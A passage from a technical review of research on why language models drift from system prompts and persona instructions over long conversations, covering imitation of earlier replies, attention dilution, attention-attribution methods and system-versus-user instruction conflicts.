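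In the 200 conversations without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28, and it was still falling at the end. The judges agreed closely, so random scoring errors can't account for the drop. But the score counts visible symptoms, so some of the drop could come from the course of the conversation rather than a failure to follow the prompt. For example, a student who has already described a chaotic morning may have less reason to mention it again. The figures are averages over all four models, which may differ considerably.

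Leins and colleagues also tried to stop the drift by inserting text just before some of the student's replies. Compared with no intervention, repeating the full persona slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a short reminder to follow the persona slowed it by 22–27%. In the most effective version, another model compared the latest ratings with those from turn 4 and wrote instructions for the student to show more or less of particular symptoms. This slowed the decline by 87%, but the researchers used the same 18 symptoms to guide the corrections and to measure their success.

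Repeating the persona next to the reply helped briefly, but it should have helped a lot if the models had only lost track of distant text. The score rose by an average of 0.8 points over four-turn intervals that included a repetition and fell by 5.2 over those that didn't. Some of that difference reflects timing, since the steep early fall came before any reminder. Using five repetitions instead of three reduced the overall decline only from 2.2 to 2.1 points per interval. Each copy disappeared after one reply, so the test doesn't show what a permanent copy would do.

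Other studies have found that drift levels off or doesn't occur. Leins and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dongre and colleagues that measured models' divergence from a goal by comparing their output probabilities with those of a policy that keeps to the goal. The divergence approached a stable level. Leins and colleagues suggest that in conversations about a task, the other speaker's requests may keep bringing up the goal, whereas the friend in their own study never restated the persona.

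*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested lost almost none of the key facts and instructions they were given, even over a very long conversation full of irrelevant text. The paper limits this conclusion to factual recall within the context window and notes that results might differ in a conversation whose topic changes a lot.

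Remembering an instruction and acting on it are separate abilities, which may explain part of the disagreement. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) argues that a model may state a constraint correctly and still break it in its next answer. Similarly, Leins and colleagues report that in earlier persona studies, models gave answers that fit the persona when asked directly, but their spontaneous behavior drifted. A test of recall would miss this kind of drift. These findings also weaken the simplest version of the attention account, in which the model can no longer attend to the system prompt, because at least some heads must still attend to the rule if the model can repeat it on request.

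### Imitation of earlier replies

If the assistant keeps breaking a rule in a transcript, another violation becomes a likely continuation. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* by constructing the conversation history. The first user message contains a rule that software can check, such as starting each response with "Indeed" or never using a certain word. Ordinary questions and answers follow. The researchers edited every earlier reply to obey the rule in one version and to break it in another, and kept the original replies in a third. The model then answered one final question.

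The table shows how often the final answer obeyed the rule. Each figure comes from 280 answers, and the rule appears once, in the first message, unless otherwise noted.

| Model | Earlier replies | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | all obey | 83% | 82% | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B | original | 63% | 53% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | all break the rule | 59% | 31% | 16% |
| Llama 3 70B | all obey, but no rule given | 51% | 56% | 59% |
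| Llama 3 70B | all break the rule, which every user message repeats | 76% | 53% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 27B | all obey | 77% | 68% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | original | 70% | 66% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 27B | all break the rule | 55% | 48% | 43% |

At 50 turns, the obedient and disobedient histories were about 4,700 and 4,900 tokens long, so dilution from length alone was almost equal. Yet Llama's obedience differed by 61 points. Llama also picked up rules from the replies alone. When it had an obedient history but no rule, its compliance rose with length to 59%. Compliance was 35% even with the original replies and no rule, because many answers avoid a forbidden word by chance.

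The most informative result comes from repeating the rule in every user message. Obedience still fell from 76% to 31%, even though the message the model was answering contained the rule and the number of copies grew with the conversation. Neither distance from the rule nor a simple shortage of rule tokens can explain that drop. The long record of disobedience in the conversation seems to have outweighed the rule.

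By contrast, Gemma 2 27B's obedience fell by 12 to 14 points between 10 and 50 turns whether or not the earlier replies obeyed the rule. Those replies affected its obedience at every conversation length, but something else that grows with the conversation must have caused most of the decline. Attention decay remains a plausible explanation for this model.

Robinette and colleagues also tested the effect of a single lapse. They inserted one reply that broke the rule into an otherwise obedient history, five turns before the final question, and let the model write the replies in between. At 25 turns, the lapse barely affected Llama 3 70B, which obeyed 81% of the time instead of 82%. But Gemma 2 27B's obedience fell from 68% to 34%, so one mistake can lead to more in some models.

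Robinette and colleagues tested older models with rules that came from the user rather than a system prompt, and they didn't measure attention. A real conversation would also rarely contain dozens of violations without a single success. Still, imitation could explain why the agent in Li and colleagues' experiment took on its partner's instructions, because the partner's messages were full of examples of those instructions being followed. Imitation also works through attention, since a head has to attend to the earlier replies to copy their pattern. A falling system share could therefore result from imitation as well as being a separate cause of drift.

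### Removing the model's own replies

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rhea*, changed the conversation history instead of adding reminders. A small model picks out lasting instructions from the user's messages, and the software always puts these first. A trained module compresses each of the assistant's old replies into eight vectors. For each new question, the system either restores an earlier exchange in full, includes its compressed form, or leaves it out.

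On a test of lasting instructions, GPT-4 scored the replies for obedience from 0 to 10. The underlying model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 5.76 by itself. A version of Rhea that kept every old reply in full scored 6.63, one that discarded them all scored 7.89, and the complete system scored 8.18. Discarding old replies therefore helped much more than keeping them, but it both shortens the context and removes bad examples, so this result fits dilution and imitation equally well. Robinette and colleagues used histories of equal length, so their results are better evidence for imitation.

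When Hong and colleagues removed the separate store of instructions, the score fell to 1.95. The system's relevance filter left out a rule about which letter to start with because the rule had little to do with a question about sports.

Hong and colleagues blame drift on the "pollution", dilution and drift of attention, but they measured replies, not attention weights. They also wrongly claim that standard attention gives every token in the context equal weight. The main decline they report, from 8.54 to 6.32, comes from comparing a two-turn test with one that averages more than 60 turns. The tests contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure drift within a conversation.

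An October 2026 version of *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* includes a conversation in which every reply must begin with the letter "r". Both the ordinary model and the improved system obeyed at turn 1 and failed at turn 4. By turn 10, only the improved system was obeying again. In this one example, the improved system broke the rule at turn 4 even though the rule had stayed in its input throughout.

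### Conflict and interference

Another explanation is that models can't suppress a strong habit for long. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave models the Stroop test, which involves naming the ink color of printed color words while ignoring what the words say. The paper was published in 2026, and the journal's summary, PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, gives results for lists in which word and ink never matched. GPT-4o named 91% of the colors correctly in lists of 5 words, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 had similar problems.

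People can keep naming the ink color through long lists. Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack executive control, the ability to strengthen attention to a task as distractions increase. In a conversation, the corresponding habit would be the model's usual way of answering, which returns as the effect of a persona or an unusual rule fades.

The Stroop results don't establish that attention to the instruction fell. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, accuracy stayed excellent when word and ink matched. But a model can get those items right by reading the word, so this doesn't show that it could still identify each ink color in a long list. Poor color recognition could explain some of the collapse. The task also differs from a conversation because it has no second speaker or series of replies.

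Experiments with text alone avoid the problem of vision. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a series of updates to the same items and had to report the latest values. Accuracy fell toward zero as outdated values piled up. The paper's explanation is that attention can filter out only a limited amount of interference and can't be strengthened on demand. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews such work and describes a test that increased the number of items to track while keeping the input length fixed. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with 2 items and below 5% with 46.

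Competing content can therefore cause failure without an increase in length. The comparison with system prompts is loose, though, because in these tests old information interferes with new information, while the question in a long conversation is whether newer text interferes with an old instruction.

### Long tasks

When a model works alone on a long task, it writes most of the context itself. If the plateau that Li and colleagues observed holds for very long outputs, attention to the instructions should stay fairly steady, but obedience can still be poor. *Instruction Capacity* cites a test of long-form writing in which Qwen2-72B, an older model, met only 24% of the requirements for particular places in a text of 16,000 tokens. This result doesn't show whether obedience declined as the text grew.

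*The Compliance Gap* (2026) placed the same instructions about how a model should do its work in different parts of the input. Compliance ranged from 26% when the instructions were in a tool's description to 65% when the input repeated them. Position accounted for 9% of the variation in compliance and the instructions' content for 36%, so a model that followed one instruction could ignore another in the same place.

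## Do attention weights show how much the prompt influences the model?

The system share shows how a head divides its attention, and studies of drift often treat it as a sign of how much the system prompt still affects the model. Researchers have disputed this use of attention weights since 2019. Later experiments suggest that the weights contain information about influence, but a simple sum or average of them can be badly misleading, partly because it misses relays.

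### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined the common practice of highlighting the words that got the most attention as the reasons for a model's decision. In most of the models studied, a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, produced a vector for every word, and a single attention layer combined these vectors to make a prediction, such as whether a movie review was positive. None of the models were transformers.

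If attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. They also computed gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in each word. They compared how each measure ranked the words with how attention ranked them, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On movie reviews, attention had a correlation of about 0.3 with deletion and 0.37 with gradients. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, all the correlations were below 0.15.

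In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, attention weights had a correlation of about 0.65 with gradients on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlation is weaker in a recurrent network because the network mixes information from other words into each word's vector, so a weight on the vector is not a weight on that word alone. Every transformer layer after the first also works on vectors that mix information from several words.

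They also replaced the attention weights while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 1 would be fully positive. The score was the same with weights that put the attention on "was", and shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Shuffling did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a model found signs of diabetes in a hospital record, where the prediction depended on a few telling words.

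Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the replacement weights. A model learns its attention together with its other parts, so weights chosen separately for each review may not come from any model that training could produce. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They ran several tests of their own, scored by F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. When they forced a model to attend equally to every word, its score on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model didn't need attention for that task, so it can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

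In another test, they gave a trained model's attention weights to a much simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On movie reviews, the simple network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the trained model's weights. The trained model's attention weights must therefore contain some information about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. One such model matched the original's score on movie reviews with clearly different attention. They concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to a reader, but that researchers should be wary of treating it as the one faithful account of how the model reached its answer. A developer who wants to know whether a system prompt shaped a reply needs a faithful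 account.

### Weight times content

Because a head's output also depends on the value vectors, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what a head actually adds for each token:

$$\lVert \alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j \rVert$$

They tested this on BERT, an older transformer from Google that can attend to words on both sides of a position. BERT marks the end of each passage with a separator token, and many heads attend heavily to it. But the separator's transformed value vector is short, and it tends to be shortest where the attention weight is highest. The correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separators therefore contributed little despite their large weights, much like the attention sinks in newer models. This explains an earlier finding that changing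 the attention on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

The lengths also worked better than the weights on a task with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a model to translate German into English and used its attention to guess which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using the weights and 25.0% using the lengths.

Measuring a vector's length still leaves out its direction. In the five-token example, the vectors copied from "English" and "French" push the reply toward different languages, and two long vectors can largely cancel each other out. Direct logit attribution accounts for direction, but it covers only what a head adds directly to the final scores. Neither method counts prompt information that arrives through a relay.

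### Learning which heads matter

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked whether attention weights can predict what happens when part of the input is removed. They tested chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini, plus a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to give the length of a player's shortest field goal in a football game. As it wrote its answer, one attention head in layer 19 attended to the lengths of all three of his field goals, while two other heads attended to text that seemed unrelated to the answer.

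An average treats all these heads alike. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead gave each head a learned coefficient. If $A_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to a piece of text $s$ while the model writes its answer, the predicted influence of $s$ is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s)$$

To find the coefficients $\theta_h$, they removed random parts of the input 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and measured how the probability of the original answer changed. Without further removals, the coefficients predicted influence on new examples about as well as a method that repeats dozens of removals for each one. Averaged attention did much worse, especially for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself.

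The removals hid the chosen tokens from every head in every layer, so no later token could absorb their content. The measured effects therefore include influence passed through intermediate tokens as well as direct attention. This strengthens the result, because attention during the answer was enough to predict the total effect fairly well. But the tests covered facts in documents and steps in a model's reasoning. A head that helps locate a number may be useless for judging the influence of a standing rule such as "Answer in English".

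### How fast a prompt fades

Xiang measured a prompt's influence inside the model instead of inferring it from attention. Two prompts normally lead to two different texts, and the texts alone would make the model's vectors differ. Xiang therefore put the same human-written continuation after both prompts, so any remaining difference in the vectors must come from the prompts.

Let $h(t)$ and $h'(t)$ be the residual-stream vectors at the same layer, $t$ tokens after each prompt. The gap between them fell roughly as a power of the distance:

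$$\lVert h'(t) - h(t) \rVert \approx C\, t^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ = 1, the gap halves each time the text doubles in length, just as a short prompt's share of uniform attention does in a long context. With a smaller $\alpha$, the gap shrinks more slowly. (This exponent $\alpha$ is unrelated to the attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$.) For most results, Xiang averaged the difference over eight continuations before measuring its size, which keeps the part that doesn't depend on the particular continuation.

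The two prompts in each pair differed by one word, in phrasing, in language or completely. There were 100 pairs of each kind, and the continuations were Wikipedia passages. The table gives the average exponents for two sizes of Pythia and for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The untrained versions have random weights.

| Model | State | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Deepest layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
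| Pythia-160m | untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | trained | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b | trained | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | untrained | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | trained | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Beyond the first layers, the exponent was about 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained models and about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained ones, so training makes the prompt fade faster. If a text grows 64 times longer, an exponent of 0.36 leaves 22% of the gap and an exponent of 0.66 leaves 6%. In trained models, the differences caused by the continuations stayed about the same size, so the shrinking gap also became harder to detect.

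How much the two prompts differed had little effect on how fast the gap shrank. In layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.69 when the prompts differed by one word and 0.70 when they were unrelated sentences. Unrelated sentences should still produce a larger gap at the start. The gap shrank more slowly for paraphrases, with an exponent of 0.59.

The later text affected the exponents in trained models. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the continuations, the exponents in untrained Pythia-160m changed by no more than 0.01, but in the deepest layer measured in trained Pythia-1b, the exponent for one-word differences fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Perhaps coherent text gives the deeper layers more relevant material to attend to, so they attend less to the prompt, but Xiang didn't test this.

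The trained models in these measurements had only been through pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, and the prompts were mostly single sentences, not instructions. A system prompt might therefore influence a chat model for longer.

In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from larger models, including ones trained to follow instructions. They had models write 100 tokens of a poem about an animal, then computed how probable the same tokens would have been if the prompt had asked the model to rate the poem instead of writing it. In Llama 3.1 8B, before chat training, the probabilities differed by an average of 0.034 per token, whereas rewording the request to write a poem changed them by only 0.010.

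The effect of the prompt faded here too. Marklová and colleagues fitted an exponential curve with a floor, rather than a power law, to the Llama results. The curve falls from about 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100, but 100 tokens are too few to determine the floor precisely. In the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the request to rate the poem continued to have a larger effect than rewording alone, and the two curves didn't converge. Part of a prompt's influence may therefore persist in some chat models, though it could still disappear over a longer text.

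### Direct attention and relay

Xiang traced the gap to its sources in Pythia-160m by splitting what each attention block adds to the residual stream into a direct part, copied from the prompt's tokens, and a relay part, copied from later tokens. The sum of both parts over all the earlier blocks matched the measured exponents to within 0.06.

The table shows the exponents in layer 11 at three stages of training. The last column gives the relay part's share of the squared gap at the end of the text.

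| Training step | Direct part | Relay part | Both together | Relay share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 97% |
| 512 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 88% |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 53% |

In the untrained model, the direct part fades much as it would in a head with uniform attention. The relay part hardly fades, because each new token picks up prompt information from earlier tokens and passes it on. By step 512, the relay part also fades, so the prompt loses influence faster.

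At the end of training, the sum of the two parts shrinks proportionally faster than either part. This can happen because they point in partly opposite directions. If the direct part pushes a vector by 10 and the relay part pushes it back by 6, the total is 4. If they later shrink to 5 and 4, the total is 1, a fall of three quarters, although neither part has fallen by more than half. Xiang therefore trusts only the sum in fully trained models, which makes it hard to say how much of the remaining influence is direct.

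Attention weights on the prompt predicted the measured fading only around training steps 512 to 1,000, even when Xiang took the value vectors into account. Earlier in training, the weights did not capture the relay. Later, attention sinks took up much of the weight. Some were punctuation marks and similar tokens inside the prompt, which can raise the prompt's share of attention without passing on anything specific to it. A sink shared by both prompts adds the same vector to both runs, so it contributes nothing to the gap between them.

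Direct attention is a better guide in the first layer, because later tokens haven't yet absorbed any information from the prompt that they could pass on. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, first-layer attention to the prompt fell in proportion to length on average, but faster over some stretches than others. The gap between the two runs followed the same pattern with larger swings, so even in this layer the weights showed when the gap changed but not by how much.

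### A limit on how long a prompt can last

Xiang's proof that relays can slow the fading but not stop it puts a limit on the gap at each layer in turn. Write $\delta_l(t)$ for its size at layer $l$ and distance $t$, and $P$ for the number of tokens in the longer prompt. Each layer obeys

$$\delta_l(t) \le K_1\,\delta_{l-1}(t) + \frac{K_2}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\delta_{l-1}(j) + \frac{K_3 P}{t}$$

where the constants $K$ depend on the model's weights. The first term is the gap already present at that position, the sum is the relay from the continuation, and the last term is direct attention to the prompt, which dilution limits.

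Before the first layer there is no gap, because the continuation's tokens are identical in both runs. The first layer therefore leaves only the last term, which falls as $P/t$. The second layer averages that gap over all positions so far. Since the sum of $1/j$ up to $t$ is about $\ln t$, the average falls only as $P \ln t / t$. Each further layer can add another factor of $\ln t$, so for a model with $L$ layers the result is

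$$\delta_L(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

The denominator eventually dominates, so the gap must shrink toward zero. The effect of a different prompt on the next token's probabilities must shrink too, provided the text in between is the same. Xiang compares this to the "no-hair" theorem in physics, by which a black hole keeps almost no trace of what formed it. But Xiang's theorem doesn't rule out that tiny effects on very many tokens could add up.

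The limit is useless at realistic lengths because its factors are so large. For a model with 12 layers and a text of 1,000 tokens, $(L + \ln t)^{L-1}$ is already about $10^{14}$, and the constant $C$ is also enormous in trained models. The measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem. The proof also assumes that the vectors entering the normalization steps never get too close to zero, which Xiang checked on sample texts but didn't prove.

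For untrained models, a simplified version of the theory makes usable predictions by assuming that every head attends uniformly and that each layer passes on a fixed fraction of the gap. Under these assumptions, the gap in the first layer should be proportional to $P/(P+t)$. When Xiang fitted this formula to untrained Pythia-1b, the best value of $P$ was 28.8, close to the actual average prompt length of 25.7 tokens. With one adjustable number per layer from the fourth layer on, the theory closely matched the curves in all 15 layers Xiang examined. It failed in the first layers of untrained Qwen, and there is no comparable theory for trained models.

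### When fading speeds up during training

Copies of Pythia from many stages of training are public, so Xiang could repeat the measurement on them with the same 400 pairs of prompts. The last column shows how much attention layer 7 gave to the first token, which indicates whether an attention sink had formed.

| Training step | Exponent, layer 1 | Exponent, layer 11 | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
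| 0 | 0.73 | 0.36 | at most 0.003 |
| 128 | 0.73 | 0.41 | at most 0.003 |
| 256 | 0.72 | 0.52 | at most 0.003 |
| 512 | 0.72 | 0.68 | at most 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.66 | at most 0.003 |
| 4,000 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.031 |
| 16,000 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.071 |
| 143,000 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.089 |

The exponent in layer 11 rose mainly between steps 128 and 512, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of training text. Attention in the deeper layers became much less uniform over the same period. The first layer didn't change until after step 1,000, when it began to favor recent tokens.

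Sinks also appeared only after step 1,000, so they can't have caused the early rise. This timing complicates the idea that sinks exist to prevent over-mixing, because relay, a form of mixing, had already weakened before any sinks appeared. Sinks may still help limit mixing later in training. The timing comes from a single model with 160 million parameters, and larger models may follow a different order.

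### Cancelling the dilution

If dilution makes a prompt fade, restoring its share of attention should preserve its influence. Xiang tested this by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens, except the first:

$$s \ln\frac{n}{P}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the model can attend to at that point, and $s$ sets the strength of the bonus. With $s$ = 1, the bonus fully offsets dilution in a head with uniform attention. For a prompt of 25 tokens in a context of 1,000, such a head would give the prompt about half of its attention instead of 2.5%. With $s$ = 0.5, the share would be about 14%.

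In untrained Pythia-160m, the full bonus lowered the exponent in layer 11 from 0.35 to 0.06, so the prompt hardly faded. In the trained model, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Xiang then adjusted the bonus for each head so that its attention to a typical prompt token would stop falling. This brought the exponent in the trained model to about zero, and in some layers the gap grew with distance. But it raised perplexity by at least 140%, which is too much for practical use. Xiang also couldn't get the adjustment to settle in the trained model, another sign that attention to the prompt and information from it are different quantities.

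To test whether extra attention to any early text would have a similar effect, Xiang ran a placebo that gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. The table compares this placebo with the original bonus in trained Pythia-160m.

| Strength | Prompt bonus: exponent, layer 11 | Prompt bonus: perplexity | Placebo: exponent, layer 11 | Placebo: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
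| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The placebo slowed the fading much less than the prompt bonus did. It had some effect because the first tokens after the prompt already carry some of the prompt's information, so attending to them strengthens the relay. Bringing the exponent down to about 0.5 raised perplexity by 2.6% with the prompt bonus and by 10.3% with the placebo.

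How much a bonus hurts performance probably depends on whether the prompt is relevant to what follows. The Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the prompts, so attention to the prompt was mostly wasted. In a small earlier test with continuations that a model had written from the prompt, the two bonuses hurt performance about equally.

Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these models. The experiment shows that attention to the prompt affects how much of its influence survives. It is weaker evidence that dilution caused the fading, because a bonus that grows with length could also offset a loss with another cause. The untrained models support the dilution account more directly, since their attention is nearly uniform and a theory with little besides dilution and relay fits their curves.

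### Obeying a French-only system prompt

A prompt can also have a lasting effect through the text it produces. Xiang let models write freely from different prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could not detect differences in the prompts' detail, phrasing or genre. But it could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where chance was 50%. The test used only three sets of prompts.

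When the text after the prompt was the same in both runs, the trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as the trace of a single changed word. So the language must have lasted mainly because each new sentence continued in the language of the one before. A model told to answer in French may keep writing French because it has already written a lot of it. It would still be obeying the system prompt, even if the prompt had little direct influence left. In this case, the imitation that Robinette and colleagues found is helpful.

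Xiang tested whether extra attention improves obedience by giving small Qwen2.5 chat models a system prompt to answer only in French and having them write 2,048 tokens. With an attention bonus of strength 0.5, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the bonus.

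The bonus also made the larger model talk about its instructions more often. The share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% without the bonus to 56–69% with it. Part of this is due to the test, which forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended, and much of the discussion was filler from that stretch. Still, a model that keeps bringing up its system prompt does not serve the user well, even if it writes entirely in French.

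A constant bonus of the same average size worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text, and it caused less of this chatter. If the benefit came from cancelling dilution, the growing bonus should have done better late in the text. The models seem to have needed only more attention on the instruction from the start. But the texts may have been too short to reveal a difference. For a 20-token prompt, the growing bonus at strength 0.5 is about 1.2 after 200 tokens and 2.3 after 2,000, so a constant bonus between those values stays fairly close to it over that range.

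The results were similar but less clear in eight-turn conversations, in which a user writing in English kept asking the larger model for the next chapter of a story. Without a bonus, 78% of conversations stayed in French throughout. A growing bonus raised this to 84% or 91%, depending on its strength, and a constant bonus of the same average size raised it to 84% or 88%. Replies had no forced length here, and the model mostly stopped talking about instructions after the first one. Each figure comes from 32 conversations, so the difference between 78% and 91% is four conversations.

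## How does a model decide between a system prompt and a user who contradicts it?

The user in Xiang's French-only tests never asked for a different language. When a user does contradict the system prompt, a low system share is only one possible cause of disobedience. Information from the system prompt may not reach the position where the model chooses its first word. It may also arrive without any sign that it came from the system prompt, so the model treats it as one request among others. Or the model may have both the rule and its source available and still follow the user. Extra attention should help in the first case, but it may do little if the model doesn't distinguish the roles, or distinguishes them but gives the difference no weight.

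### How often the system prompt wins

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chat models on 41 pairs of instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain English. Each instruction came from the system prompt in half of the tests and from the user in the other half. A program checked which instruction each reply followed. With 50 tasks, five wordings of each side's demand and the controls, this came to 114,800 prompts per model.

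When given only one of the two instructions, every model followed it at least 94% of the time on average, so the models could follow either one. When the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10%, for Llama 3.1 8B, to 96%.

As a control, the researchers put both instructions in a single user message and counted how often the model followed the first one. They then subtracted this from the share that followed the same instruction in the system message:

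| Model | Effect of using the system message |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 points |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −26 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 points |

Gemma 3's chat template has no system role and adds the system text to the user's message, which probably explains its score near zero. But both Llama models were much less likely to follow an instruction from the system than the same instruction from the user. These were single exchanges with short instructions, and using the system message put only a few extra marker tokens between the two conflicting instructions, so dilution can hardly account for a drop of 29 points.

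Splitting instructions between messages may affect which one a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the text of conflicting instructions fixed and varied how they were presented to 14 open models. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting lines, 72% to 95% followed the first when both lines shared a message, but only 23% to 63% did when each line had its own message. The control for the Llama models put both instructions in one message, while the system test put them in two. Part of the apparent penalty for the system role may therefore come from the message boundary, although Laddha and colleagues didn't test Llama.

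They also placed an operator's rule in the system message (the developer message for the gpt-oss models) and a contradictory line in a later message from the user, a tool or a saved note. Among replies that took a side, the Qwen 3 models followed the rule 6% to 17% of the time, the Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, gpt-oss-20b 63% and gpt-oss-120b 76%. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow the hierarchy. Counting replies that took neither side as failures lowers the gpt-oss scores to 35% and 51% and narrows their lead.

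The rule's distance from the end of the input could explain some of these results. Moving the operator's rule to the end raised its success by 20 to 48 points in Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points in gpt-oss. But distance doesn't explain why, when the task was to call a tool or write a file, a rule at the start won less often in the real system message than in a user message that labeled the same text as the operator's policy. The drop appeared in every model and ranged from 6 to 49 points. The system message in these tests also contained the tool descriptions, so the drop may have been due to the surrounding text rather than the system role. It disappeared in formatting tasks, which involved no such tools.

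### What each instruction adds to the first word

Counting replies doesn't reveal what happens inside the model. Direct logit attribution, which multiplies an attention weight by the effect of the copied value on a candidate word's score, can compare the two instructions before the model writes anything. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, added up these contributions over all layers $l$ and heads $h$. For the set $S$ of tokens in the system's instruction, the total is

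$$C_S = \sum_{j \in S} \sum_{l,h} \alpha_{t,j}^{(l,h)} \left( r \cdot W_O^{(l,h)} v_j^{(l,h)} \right)$$

Here $t$ is the last position of the prompt and $r$ is the direction that raises the score of the word the model predicts. The same sum over the user's instruction gives $C_U$. Zeng turned the totals into shares:

$$s_S = \frac{C_S}{C_S + C_U}, \qquad s_U = \frac{C_U}{C_S + C_U}$$

In the five-token example with "Speak English" and "Use French", one head copied 0.4 toward "I" from "English" and 0.6 toward "Je" from "French". Suppose the model predicts "Je", and let $r$ be the direction that favors "Je" over "I". Then $C_S$ is −0.4, $C_U$ is 0.6 and their sum is 0.2. Dividing each by the sum gives shares of −2 for the system and 3 for the user. The shares add up to 1 but aren't percentages, and they have opposite signs because the two instructions favor different words.

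The shares can also mislead. Suppose we add a second head in which "English" contributes −0.5 and "French" contributes 0.1, so that the totals become −0.9 and 0.7. If the MLPs still make the model predict "Je", the system's share is −0.9 / −0.2 = 4.5 and the user's is −3.5. The system's instruction has a large positive share even though it works against the predicted word. This happens because the larger share always goes to the instruction whose total has the larger absolute value, whether that total is positive or negative.

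Zeng applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, using system prompts and user messages that conflicted over language, length or the use of keywords. For comparison, Zeng also put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a large majority of professionals and the other to a minority.

| Conflict | System or majority has the larger share | Shares have opposite signs | System or majority has the larger share when signs are opposite |
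|---|---|---|---|
| System against user | 6.5% | 25.6% | 10.9% |
| Majority against minority | 71.0% | 16.4% | 71.7% |

(The paper describes the last column as a percentage of all prompts, but 71.7% can't be part of 16.4%, so it must refer to the prompts with opposite signs.)

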